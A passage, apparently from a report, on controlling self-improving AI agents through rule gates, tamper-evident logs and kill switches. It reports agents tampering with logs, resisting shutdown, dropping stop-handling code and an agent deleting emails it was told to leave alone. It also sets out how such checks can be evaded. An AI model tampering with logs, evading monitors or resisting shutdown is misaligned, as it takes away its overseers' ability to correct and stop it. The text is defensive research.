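The other explanation is that rules conflict. "Ask the customer before changing a booking" and "finish the task without unnecessary questions" could each fix a real failure, but they give the agent contradictory advice. Sensible rules can also do harm when they all push the agent towards the same behavior. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observed an agent that kept adding checks to its workflow after failures on difficult tasks. Each check was reasonable, but the workflow became so cautious that it rejected valid actions and stopped early. It then did worse on simple tasks than a version the researchers had kept closer to the original design.

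To guard against such combined effects, the Harness replays all stored cases with all active rules in force and reports a problem if any score has dropped by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why this check could not have caught Luna's decline. It replays only sessions stored after a confirmed failure, while the decline showed up across the whole stream of tasks. Its threshold applies to each case, but the fourth-quarter deficit averaged only 0.016 and was spread over many tasks. And a replay might not reproduce any trouble the agent had finding the right rule during live work.

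A cumulative sum would be better at detecting many small drops, but an operator would struggle to use one here because tasks vary in difficulty. The researchers could see the decline only because they had run the same model on the same tasks without the Harness, which few companies would do in normal operation. A simpler precaution is to limit the number of active rules, which this study did not do.

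### With and without a gate

The most important missing experiment would compare this gate with one that accepts every rule immediately. Both agents would get the same notices and write rules in the same way, and both would keep the guard on the whole rule set. Without this experiment, nobody knows whether the 211 rejected rules would have done much harm in real work, or whether the gate improved the final scores.

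*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison made at the Chinese company Tencent. An agent wrote new skills after each of five rounds of Terminal-Bench tasks. One version kept every skill. The other tested each skill alone, then added skills to the active set only if they improved the set's joint score on separate tasks.

| Round | Score without gate (skills) | Score with gate (skills) |
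|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% (35) | 52% (5) |
| 2 | 60% (68) | 58% (15) |
| 3 | 62% (105) | 62% (25) |
| 4 | 52% (141) | 68% (30) |
| 5 | 50% (179) | 72% (37) |

The joint test seems to have helped. When the researchers removed it and kept every skill that had passed its individual test, the final set grew to 58 skills and the score fell from 72% to 64%. This fits the idea that individually harmless changes can be harmful together.

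Removing eight harmful skills from the ungated agent's final set afterwards raised its score by only about two points, because the agent had written later skills with the faulty ones in its input. An operator who deletes a bad skill may also have to find everything the agent wrote while following it.

These results are less certain than they look in the table. The scores come from the 50 tasks the agent had learned from, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The gate relied on only 14 tasks, from the same family of benchmarks on which Zeng and colleagues found that a single run was not enough to identify better skills. On 25 new tasks, the gated skills raised the score from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks.

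*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, comparing agents with and without a gate in 12 settings. For each skill, a language model writes about eight tests based on the skill's past successes and failures, and later versions of the skill must pass them. With the gate, accuracy was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher on old tasks and 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new ones. The gate added about 14% to the cost.

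Yi and colleagues also tested letting the agent repair rejected changes. When the tests stayed the same, 9% of the repaired changes that passed did worse on old tasks. The figure was 24% when the system wrote new tests after seeing each repair, since a repair can pass more easily if it influences the tests.

The tests also helped human reviewers. When eighteen graduate students judged whether proposed changes were harmful, they were right 54.8% of the time without the tests and 84.6% with them. Requiring human approval may therefore achieve little if the reviewer sees only the text of the change.

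In a separate test of interacting changes, even this gate caught only 71% of the problems, and only 52% when five skills changed together. It also did poorly on irreversible actions, because a replay starts from a clean copy of the environment, but the real environment can't be reset after the action.

### What the gate leaves open

The Harness measures whether the agent does its job reliably, so a rule can pass even if it makes the agent less safe. A rule to grant refunds to get good ratings, like the habit in Shao and colleagues' simulation, could pass if the evaluator counted a satisfied customer as a completed task. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a gate also check where a change came from and whether it expands what the agent may do. An operator could add safety tests to the Harness, but the Harness study didn't include any.

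Coverage was also uneven. At most five replayed sessions determined whether a rule was kept, and a configuration mistake ended many airline replays before they reached the relevant step. According to the paper, forward trials settled every case that replay did not. If so, about two thirds of the accepted rules were never tested on a protected case. But this is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of validation events, most of which were replays outside Terminal-Bench, so the true share is unclear.

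Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not trying to defeat the gate. One that was trying to could save its instructions somewhere the Harness doesn't check, or write a rule that causes harm none of the scores measure. It might not even need approval, since new rules apply provisionally. It could presumably keep submitting reworded versions of a rejected rule and follow each one until the verdict arrived. Where replay is possible, the operator could close this gap by applying new rules only in replays until they pass. This wouldn't work for a forward trial, because it tests the rule on live work.

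## Logs the agent cannot rewrite unnoticed: Agent Flight Recorder and PunkGo

The Self-Healing Harness tests a new rule by replaying stored sessions, so its results are reliable only if the records of those sessions are accurate. Monitoring, rollback and accident investigations also depend on accurate records. According to Greenblatt (2026), agents involved in a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs while working out how to trick the program that scored them.

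A log can have four properties that are easy to confuse. Integrity means that nobody can change an entry unnoticed, and ordering means that nobody can rearrange the entries unnoticed. External verifiability means that outsiders can check both without trusting the operator. Completeness means that no event is missing. Standard cryptography provides the first three with little computation, but not completeness, because no calculation on a log's entries can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

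### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the billing agent's log has four entries, and someone later changes the second from 412 customer records to 12. (The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

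| Entry | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a bug report | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Opened 412 (now 12) customer records | 7c1e | b90d |
| 3 | Edited the invoice code | e845 | 06f7 |
| 4 | Ran 90 tests | 51cb | d2a9 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the forger replaces 7c1e with b90d, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash still covers 7c1e. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle also causes a mismatch.

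The forger can get around this by recomputing all three later hashes, which produces a valid chain because anyone can run the hash function. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because what remains is still a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Since the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it, the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

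The remedy, called anchoring, is to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the forger can't reach. The rewritten chain above ends in d2a9, which doesn't match the outside copy, 51cb. But anchoring protects only entries made before the last anchor. If the operator anchors every hour and the forger takes over at 10:59, the forger can still rewrite everything since 10:00 without being noticed.

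### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key can make the entries harder to forge, but an attacker who takes over the machine also gets the key. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by having the machine keep replacing its key. It starts with a secret key A_0, which a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. For each entry j, it then does three things:

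1. It computes a checksum of the chain's latest hash using the current key A_j.
2. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
3. It permanently erases A_j.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The hash function is impractical to reverse, so the attacker can't produce valid checksums for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can still check them all because it can compute every key from A_0.

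From entry 501 on, the attacker can write anything. For a self-improving agent, the "break-in" could be a self-modification that reaches the logging code. The entries before that change would still be trustworthy, which at least helps an investigator find where things went wrong.

The attacker can also delete old entries. The trusted machine will detect this the next time the two machines communicate, but Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion. Preventing it requires write-once storage, such as a recordable disc, a paper printout or, today, cloud storage that blocks overwriting. They also note that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. Most agents run on computers with such a connection, so sending entries this way is probably the best first step.

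A trusted execution environment could also hold the keys and run the recorder, which would make both much harder to tamper with. This is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation from the operating system and can prove to outsiders which code it is running.

### Short proofs from Merkle trees

An auditor may have to go through all the other entries in a hash chain to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a log with eight entries, the recorder hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then hashes these in pairs to get H12, H34, H56 and H78. It hashes those in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes these two together to get a single root.

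To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then

1. hashes entry 3 and combines the result with H4 to get H34,
2. combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and
3. combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the anchored root.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving one event's presence in a log of 80 million events could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB, and doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the tree-based proof.

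A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the last check. An auditor who saved the root when the log had four entries has H1234. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies H5678, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give the new root. If they do, the first four entries haven't changed. For most other lengths, the proof needs a few more hashes. Auditors who compare roots can also catch an operator who shows different versions of the log to different people.

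### Two recorders built for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques in a prototype that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Each entry has eight fields: the proposed action, the result of any policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the agent's code and tools, and any other agent that had delegated the task. The version field is particularly useful for a self-improving agent because it links each action to the version that took it. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, so a monitor that needs it has to get it elsewhere.

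The recorder chains the entries and puts each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash and records the new hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's hash no longer matches.

PunkGo is meant for agents on personal computers. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each one against the agent's permissions and a budget. It then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The owner can also require human approval for certain actions.

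| | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Between the agent and its tools | Beside the agent, which runs its own tools and reports the results |
| What users must trust | The recorder while it writes; afterwards, the anchor or an outside copy | The PunkGo program, the hardware and anyone with administrator rights |
| Median time per entry | 0.048 ms (0.020 ms for plain logging) | 0.7 to 1.3 ms, depending on the action |
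| Size | 512 bytes per entry (272 for plain logging) | 448 bytes for a proof in a log of 10,000 entries |
| Tampering test | Edits, deletions, reordering and forked logs, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries; all detected | One edit to a stored entry; detected |

Both are fast enough for most agents, since a call to a language model usually takes seconds. The Flight Recorder's slowest entries took about 30 ms, because every hundredth entry closes a batch. PunkGo took 19 ms to produce a proof for a log of 10,000 entries. A test with 100,000 was impractical because the program reloads every hash each time it adds an entry. Zhang considers this an engineering problem that better loading would fix.

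The Flight Recorder's tests also measured what each layer contributes. With only the hash chain, the verifier caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed changes to the log's last entry because there was no later entry to expose them. Adding Merkle batches allowed it to catch those changes too. Only anchoring caught forks, which are second versions of the log that are valid all the way through, like the rewritten chain in the example above.

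The theory predicts this, so the tests mainly confirm that the code works. The entries were synthetic, and a script tampered with them. The result for Merkle batches also holds only if the forger can't replace the stored root, which again requires keeping a copy of it elsewhere.

PunkGo has two weaknesses that its cryptography can't fix. First, it doesn't run commands itself. It records what the agent reports and checks only the report's format. A billing agent that ran 90 tests could report 400, and PunkGo would issue a valid proof of the false entry. Zhang acknowledges this but argues that proof of who claimed what and when is still valuable.

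Second, PunkGo doesn't log refused actions. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them outside its permissions. PunkGo refused those five and recorded only the other 15. A monitor reading this log couldn't tell if the agent had repeatedly tried to open a forbidden folder. Refused attempts also appear to use none of the agent's budget, because the published design checks permissions before deducting anything, although Zhang argues that attempts do use up the budget and that this discourages probing. PunkGo could be extended to log refusals, and for a self-improving agent this should probably be the default.

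### What the log leaves out

The Flight Recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but it is not designed to capture every action. If an action bypasses it, the log will still look normal.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the program writing the log is unreliable. They added a chain to the harness of a coding agent called aider and made the harness falsify its log in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 falsified logs passed the chain's verification. A self-improving agent that edits its own logging code could cause the same problem, as agent 114 did when it removed the markers.

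Harnesses also lose information without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the logs indicated a gap.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second log outside the harness. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded each program that started and each file that changed. Entries missing from the harness's log were omissions, and entries found only there were fabrications or alterations. This comparison caught all 28 falsified logs. In a stricter test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

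The second log needs both its record of the model's traffic and its record of running programs. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the traffic record also contained the false result. The program record still contained the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

These runs covered five harnesses and lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to apply to an agent that works for weeks. The method also needs a short set of rules for reading each log format. If a self-improving agent changed its log format, those rules would break, and someone outside the agent would have to update them.

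*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires auditors to check an agent's log against a second record. Suppose a company claims that it logs every email its agent sends. The auditor compares the agent's log with the log of the mail server that every outgoing email must pass through. An email that appears only in the server's log contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if the server's log is complete and every email in each log also appears in the other. If the server's log is missing, the claim is undecidable, even if the agent's log is properly signed and chained.

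So the recorder has to sit on the only path to the agent's tools. In the stricter test, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The Flight Recorder's designers also suggest running the recorder in a trusted execution environment so that outsiders can check that it is the published version, but they haven't built this yet.

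A recorder can miss detail even if all of the agent's actions pass through it. If the billing agent writes a tool that opens 400 customer records and sends a summary somewhere, a log of tool calls may show only one call to a tool named "check_invoices". The recorder must also cover the files, programs and network connections that each call uses.

### Recording self-modifications as events

Most logs record an agent's actions but leave its instructions and tools in ordinary files. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) proposes putting all of these in one log. Its system, ActiveGraph, computes the agent's current state by applying every event in the log in order, a technique called event sourcing. The agent changes a rule by adding an event, so the old rule stays in the log.

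This makes rollback simple in principle. If the billing agent's fourteenth self-modification turns out badly, the operator can rebuild the agent from the events before that change. A language model may answer differently the second time, so ActiveGraph stores all model and tool responses and reuses them during a replay. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's own code and stops at the first event that differs from the original.

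An operator can also branch a run from any point. If a run has 200 steps and the change came at step 150, the system can rerun only the steps from 150 on, once with the change and once without. Nakajima suggests this as a way to evaluate self-modifications that takes little compute. A single run of each branch would give very noisy results, as Zeng and colleagues found when they compared skills on single runs, so the operator would need to repeat both branches several times.

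Nakajima does not test any of this with a self-improving agent. The paper's demonstration is an investment research task with 671 events. Each run produces identical logs because every model and tool response comes from a saved file. The demonstration shows that replay works on saved data, but not whether replay helps people find and undo bad changes.

A very long log also takes a long time to replay, and ActiveGraph can't yet start from a saved midpoint. Changes to a model's weights would be awkward to record, since an event could hardly contain more than a reference to a saved copy. The log could also be incomplete if the agent can edit ActiveGraph itself, because the agent could then change its behaviour without adding an event. ActiveGraph would therefore have to run outside the trust boundary.

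### Where to anchor

An operator can anchor a log in several places. A timestamping service signs the log's hash together with the current time. A third party can record the hash in a transparency log, which is a Merkle tree open to inspection. A second organisation, such as an auditor, can hold the latest hash or a full copy of the log. A public blockchain stores the hash where no single party can remove it.

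Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain because two companies in a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate that logging 100,000 entries, anchored every 100, would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. At one entry per second, anchoring every 100 entries leaves at most about 100 seconds of the log unprotected. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the unprotected stretch grows.

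They concede that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that timestamping or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test these alternatives. A company that mainly wants to check its own billing agent would gain little from a blockchain, since it could send the latest hash to its auditor every minute.

If someone destroys the log, an anchored hash proves that it existed, but only a full copy held by a second organisation can restore it. Users of a hosted model may already have a partial copy, because the model's provider can store every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their own record exactly. The provider's copy wouldn't be an independent check for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI running agents on its own models.

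An anchor shows only that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, not that the record is true. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that a compromised recorder could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Fees and delays can also cause entries to reach a blockchain out of order, so the recorder should number them itself.

### Keeping a log without keeping everyone's data

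A detailed log of the billing agent's work would contain a lot of customer data, and a customer may have a right to have that data erased. Deleting an entry would break the chain. The usual solution is to chain only a hash of each entry's content and store the content elsewhere, encrypted. The operator can then erase the content, or the key to it, without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine and clears old content this way. The system also logs each erasure, so there is a record that content was removed and when.

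Encryption also lets an operator show an auditor only part of a log. The Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each entry from a key for the whole batch, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But this makes a single entry harder to erase, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the entry's key after it is deleted. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, and must first arrange to keep the other entries readable.

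Hashes can also reveal personal data. Anyone who finds the hash of a customer number can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random string to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

Putting even such hashes on a public blockchain is risky because nobody can delete them. According to heise online's *Right to erasure*, a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The Board adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in July. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not giving more guidance on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. Anchoring one root for a large batch is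 safer than anchoring a hash for each entry, and keeping a private copy with an auditor avoids permanent publication.

### Who reads the log

Crosby and Wallach point out that a log nobody examines can't reveal tampering. Website certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, are an example. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that let anyone look for certificates that should not exist. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs some of these public logs, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders, as it explains in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*,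 Cloudflare's alert system had missed the certificates because they were for a numerical address, and the company had not set up adequate filtering.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered logs either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 agent logs and asked models and people to find the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. When three people read each log and the majority decided, they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

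It therefore makes sense to divide the work. A program outside the agent can verify the chain and compare the two logs after every session, since these checks are mechanical and need little computation. A monitor can look for harmful behaviour in the recorded actions, and people can investigate any mismatch. The Flight Recorder's separate fields should help them. In one simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field found it directly.

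The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when the logs disagree. A sensible default would be to block further self-modifications until someone has explained the discrepancy, because each new change would make it harder to tell which version of the agent caused it.

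## A kill switch the agent cannot disable

An agent that is doing damage has to be stopped altogether, not just blocked from modifying itself, and telling it to stop may not work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

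The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was too big for the model's input, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction to wait. The reports rest on Yue's own posts and differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent told Yue that it had saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. That self-modification offers little protection, since the agent could lose the new rule as easily as the old instruction.

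Yue's messages were stop requests. A stop request reaches the agent as text, so it works only if the harness delivers it before the next action and the model complies. Ending the processes required neither, because the operating system did it. This was an out-of-band cut, but not a very secure one, because a program with broad rights on a computer can usually schedule its own restart. An agent working against its controls might have done so.

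Researchers have tried to build both agents that accept a stop request and switches that work whether or not the agent accepts it.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent that learns from rewards can come to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it. Suppose the billing agent earns 6 points for repairing a test copy of the database and 10 for repairing the live one. The operator interrupts half of all live repairs, and an interrupted repair earns nothing. Live repairs therefore earn 5 points on average, so the agent learns to repair only the copy. If it found a way to block interruptions, it would earn the full 10 points for each live repair, and could learn to do so instead.

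In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods without this bias. In their model, a person interrupts the agent by temporarily taking over its actions. What the agent learns from an interruption depends on how it values the step just before it, here opening the live database. That step earns nothing itself and leads to either a repair worth 10 or a forced stop worth 0.

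- Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a step by the action that actually came next. Half the time that is the forced stop, so the value settles at about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Q-learning, another standard method, values a step by the best action available next, even if the agent didn't get to take it. The value settles at about 10.

With Sarsa, the agent prefers the test copy at 6 points, while with Q-learning it keeps choosing the live database, as it would if nobody ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is too after a small change.

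Their proof covers interruptions after which the agent keeps learning, not a permanent shutdown. It also concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent that already knows what a shutdown is could plan to avoid one even if it had never been shut down.

A self-improvement loop can also bring the bias back. If the evaluator scores a stopped run as zero, the gate will favour versions that operators stop less often. Some of those versions will behave better, but others may simply be harder to stop. The evaluator could leave stopped runs out of the score, and people could deal separately with the reason for each stop.

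### An agent that gains from being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent wants what the person it works for wants, but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action that would be worth either 10 or −10 to that person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

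Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the switch prevents the bad outcome. The agent does better by leaving the decision to the person, who knows something it doesn't.

People also make mistakes. If p is the agent's confidence that the action is good and e is the chance that the person decides wrongly, then

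- acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), and
- waiting is worth 10(p − e).

Waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be (e < 1 − p).

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, person never wrong | Value of waiting, person wrong 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
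| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

This is a problem for a self-improving agent, which may well become more confident as it gains experience, whether or not the confidence is justified. An agent that is 60% confident has good reason to listen to someone who errs 10% of the time, but one that is 95% confident would expect to do better by bypassing that person.

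Without this uncertainty, the incentive can point the other way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. In simplified form, let g be the chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, and f the lower chance if it interferes. If the agent values carrying on at U and being stopped at P, interfering gains it

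(g − f) × (U − P)

This is positive whenever the agent prefers to carry on, however slightly.

The theorem needs several assumptions, and Thorstad doubts that they support strong conclusions about catastrophe. One is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent could similarly give weight to the request itself. Thorstad also argues that the technical methods for making agents accept shutdown considerably reduce their performance, so it matters how common resistance is. In the most comprehensive experiments Thorstad reviews, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, though sufficiently explicit instructions brought this close to zero.

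### Acceptance may not carry over to the next version

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, took up the problem that matters most for self-improving agents. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. As Thorstad lists the conditions, a corrigible agent

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
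- does not manipulate or deceive them,
- tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the last. Soares and colleagues examined a proposal to compensate the agent whenever someone presses its button, so that being stopped is exactly as good, by the agent's own measure, as carrying on. The agent then gains nothing by blocking or pressing the button.

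But it also gains nothing by giving the next version a working button. Suppose the billing agent is about to rewrite itself and can either keep or drop the code that obeys a stop command. That code takes a little time to run, so the new version would fix 100 bugs with it and 101 without it. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the button.

| New version | If nobody presses (90%) | If someone presses (10%), with compensation | Expected value |
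|---|---|---|---|
| With the stop code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without the stop code | 101 | 101 | 101 |

The agent leaves out the code for obeying a stop command because of one bug. Until then, it would have obeyed every stop command and passed any test of whether it did. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and could not show that any of them met all their conditions.

Today's agents don't calculate like this, but a loop that keeps whatever scores higher could have the same result. Code that handles a stop command takes some time to run, and ordinary benchmark tasks don't reward it, so one of many edits may eventually remove it as unnecessary. A model's willingness to stop could presumably weaken too, as willingness to refuse harmful requests did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

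An operator can give every new version a stop test before it passes the gate. The test is easy to run and should catch versions that have accidentally lost the ability to respond to a stop command. It can't show how a version will react to a stop command in the middle of a real task, especially if the version can tell a test from a real task. The operator therefore also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's reaction.

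### Cutting the agent off, layer by layer

An agent needs a running program, passwords or keys, a network connection, computing hardware and electricity, and an operator can take away any of these. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order, starting with monitoring and ending with the electricity grid. The table below follows a similar order but starts with the agent's own program.

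| Layer | What the operator does | What could keep the agent going |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Ends every program in the agent's virtual machine | A scheduled restart, or a copy on another machine |
| Credentials | Revokes the agent's keys and passwords | Credentials that nobody knows it has, or sessions already open |
| Network | Blocks its connections | Any connection the operator misses |
| Computing hardware | Halts the servers or chips | Copies in other data centres |
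| Power | Disconnects the electricity | Batteries and backup generators |

At the process layer, shutting down the agent's whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) is safer than looking for the right program to stop, because the agent may have started background tasks under other names. A harness can also report that it has stopped a task that is still running, as Li and colleagues found with Claude Code.

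Revoking credentials is often the most practical way for a business to cut off an agent. Without its keys, the billing agent can't open the customer database or send email. If it uses a hosted model, revoking access to the model also stops the agent from deciding anything new, even if its harness keeps running. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order still takes effect if the agent tries to evade it, but this kind of switch can only revoke credentials that the company knows about.

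Cutting the network connection stops the agent from affecting anything outside its machine and keeps its memory available for investigators. Cutting the power erases that memory and is also difficult. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. They conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to a rogue system quickly.

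Cuts further down the table usually affect more bystanders, since one data centre may serve thousands of customers. Each layer can also have narrow and broad cuts. In *AI Kill Switches*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a data centre. They also note that each layer has its own owner. The billing company can revoke its own keys in seconds, but if it rents its servers, it has to ask the cloud provider to pull a cable.

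### A permission that runs out

An agent can stop a kill command from reaching it by blocking the connection. An expiring permission avoids this problem because the agent may run only while someone outside keeps renewing it, so losing the connection stops the agent. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a proposal of this kind from Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message every minute.

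In a simple version for the billing agent:

1. A server outside the trust boundary issues a permission that is valid for 60 seconds, and signs it cryptographically so that the agent can't forge one.
2. The server issues a new permission every 20 seconds unless someone has ordered a stop.
3. A program outside the agent checks the signature and the time, and halts the agent when its latest permission expires.

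Suppose the server issues a permission at 12:00:00 and the operator orders a stop a moment later. No new permission arrives at 12:00:20, and the old one runs out at 12:01:00. The agent can therefore run for at most 60 seconds after a stop order. If the order comes just before the next renewal is due, the agent has about 40 seconds left.

Two details can lengthen this. The clock on the agent's machine may be slow, and the program may check the permission only between actions. The longest run is then

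longest run = validity + clock error + longest action

If a permission lasts 60 seconds, the clock is 2 seconds slow and an action takes 45 seconds, the agent can keep acting for up to 60 + 2 + 45 = 107 seconds after the server issues its last permission. If the checking program can interrupt an action, the limit drops to about 62 seconds. The 60 seconds must run from the time of issue, since otherwise the agent could gain time by delaying delivery. The server must not issue permissions in advance, or the agent could save them up.

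The drawback is that if the server fails for more than a minute, every agent that depends on it halts, including healthy ones, perhaps in the middle of a job. A one-hour permission would let agents work through longer faults, but it would also let a misbehaving agent run for up to an hour. How long the permission should last depends on whether an unnecessary stop or a late one would do more harm.

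If the permission check runs in a harness that the agent can edit, the agent can bypass it. One good place for the check is in the services the agent uses. If the customer database rejects any key older than 60 seconds, the agent can be cut off even if nothing on its own machine works properly.

A kill switch could also be built into the chip itself. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank's researchers say they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

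### Guillotine: a switch built into the computer

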